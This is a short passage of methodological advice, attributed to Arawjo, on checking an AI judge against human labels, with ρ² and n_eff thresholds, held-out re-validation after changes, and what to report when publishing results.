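If the new ρ² is below 0.2, Arawjo advises the team to analyse the human labels alone or improve the judge. An improved judge needs a new check on held-out data, because the study's labels can't test it fairly after guiding the changes. He also asks researchers to publish the judge's exact version and prompt, how they sampled the items, how they kept the tuning data separate, and the ρ² and n_eff for each result. These figures give the next team to use a similar judge a realistic starting value for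 its plan.
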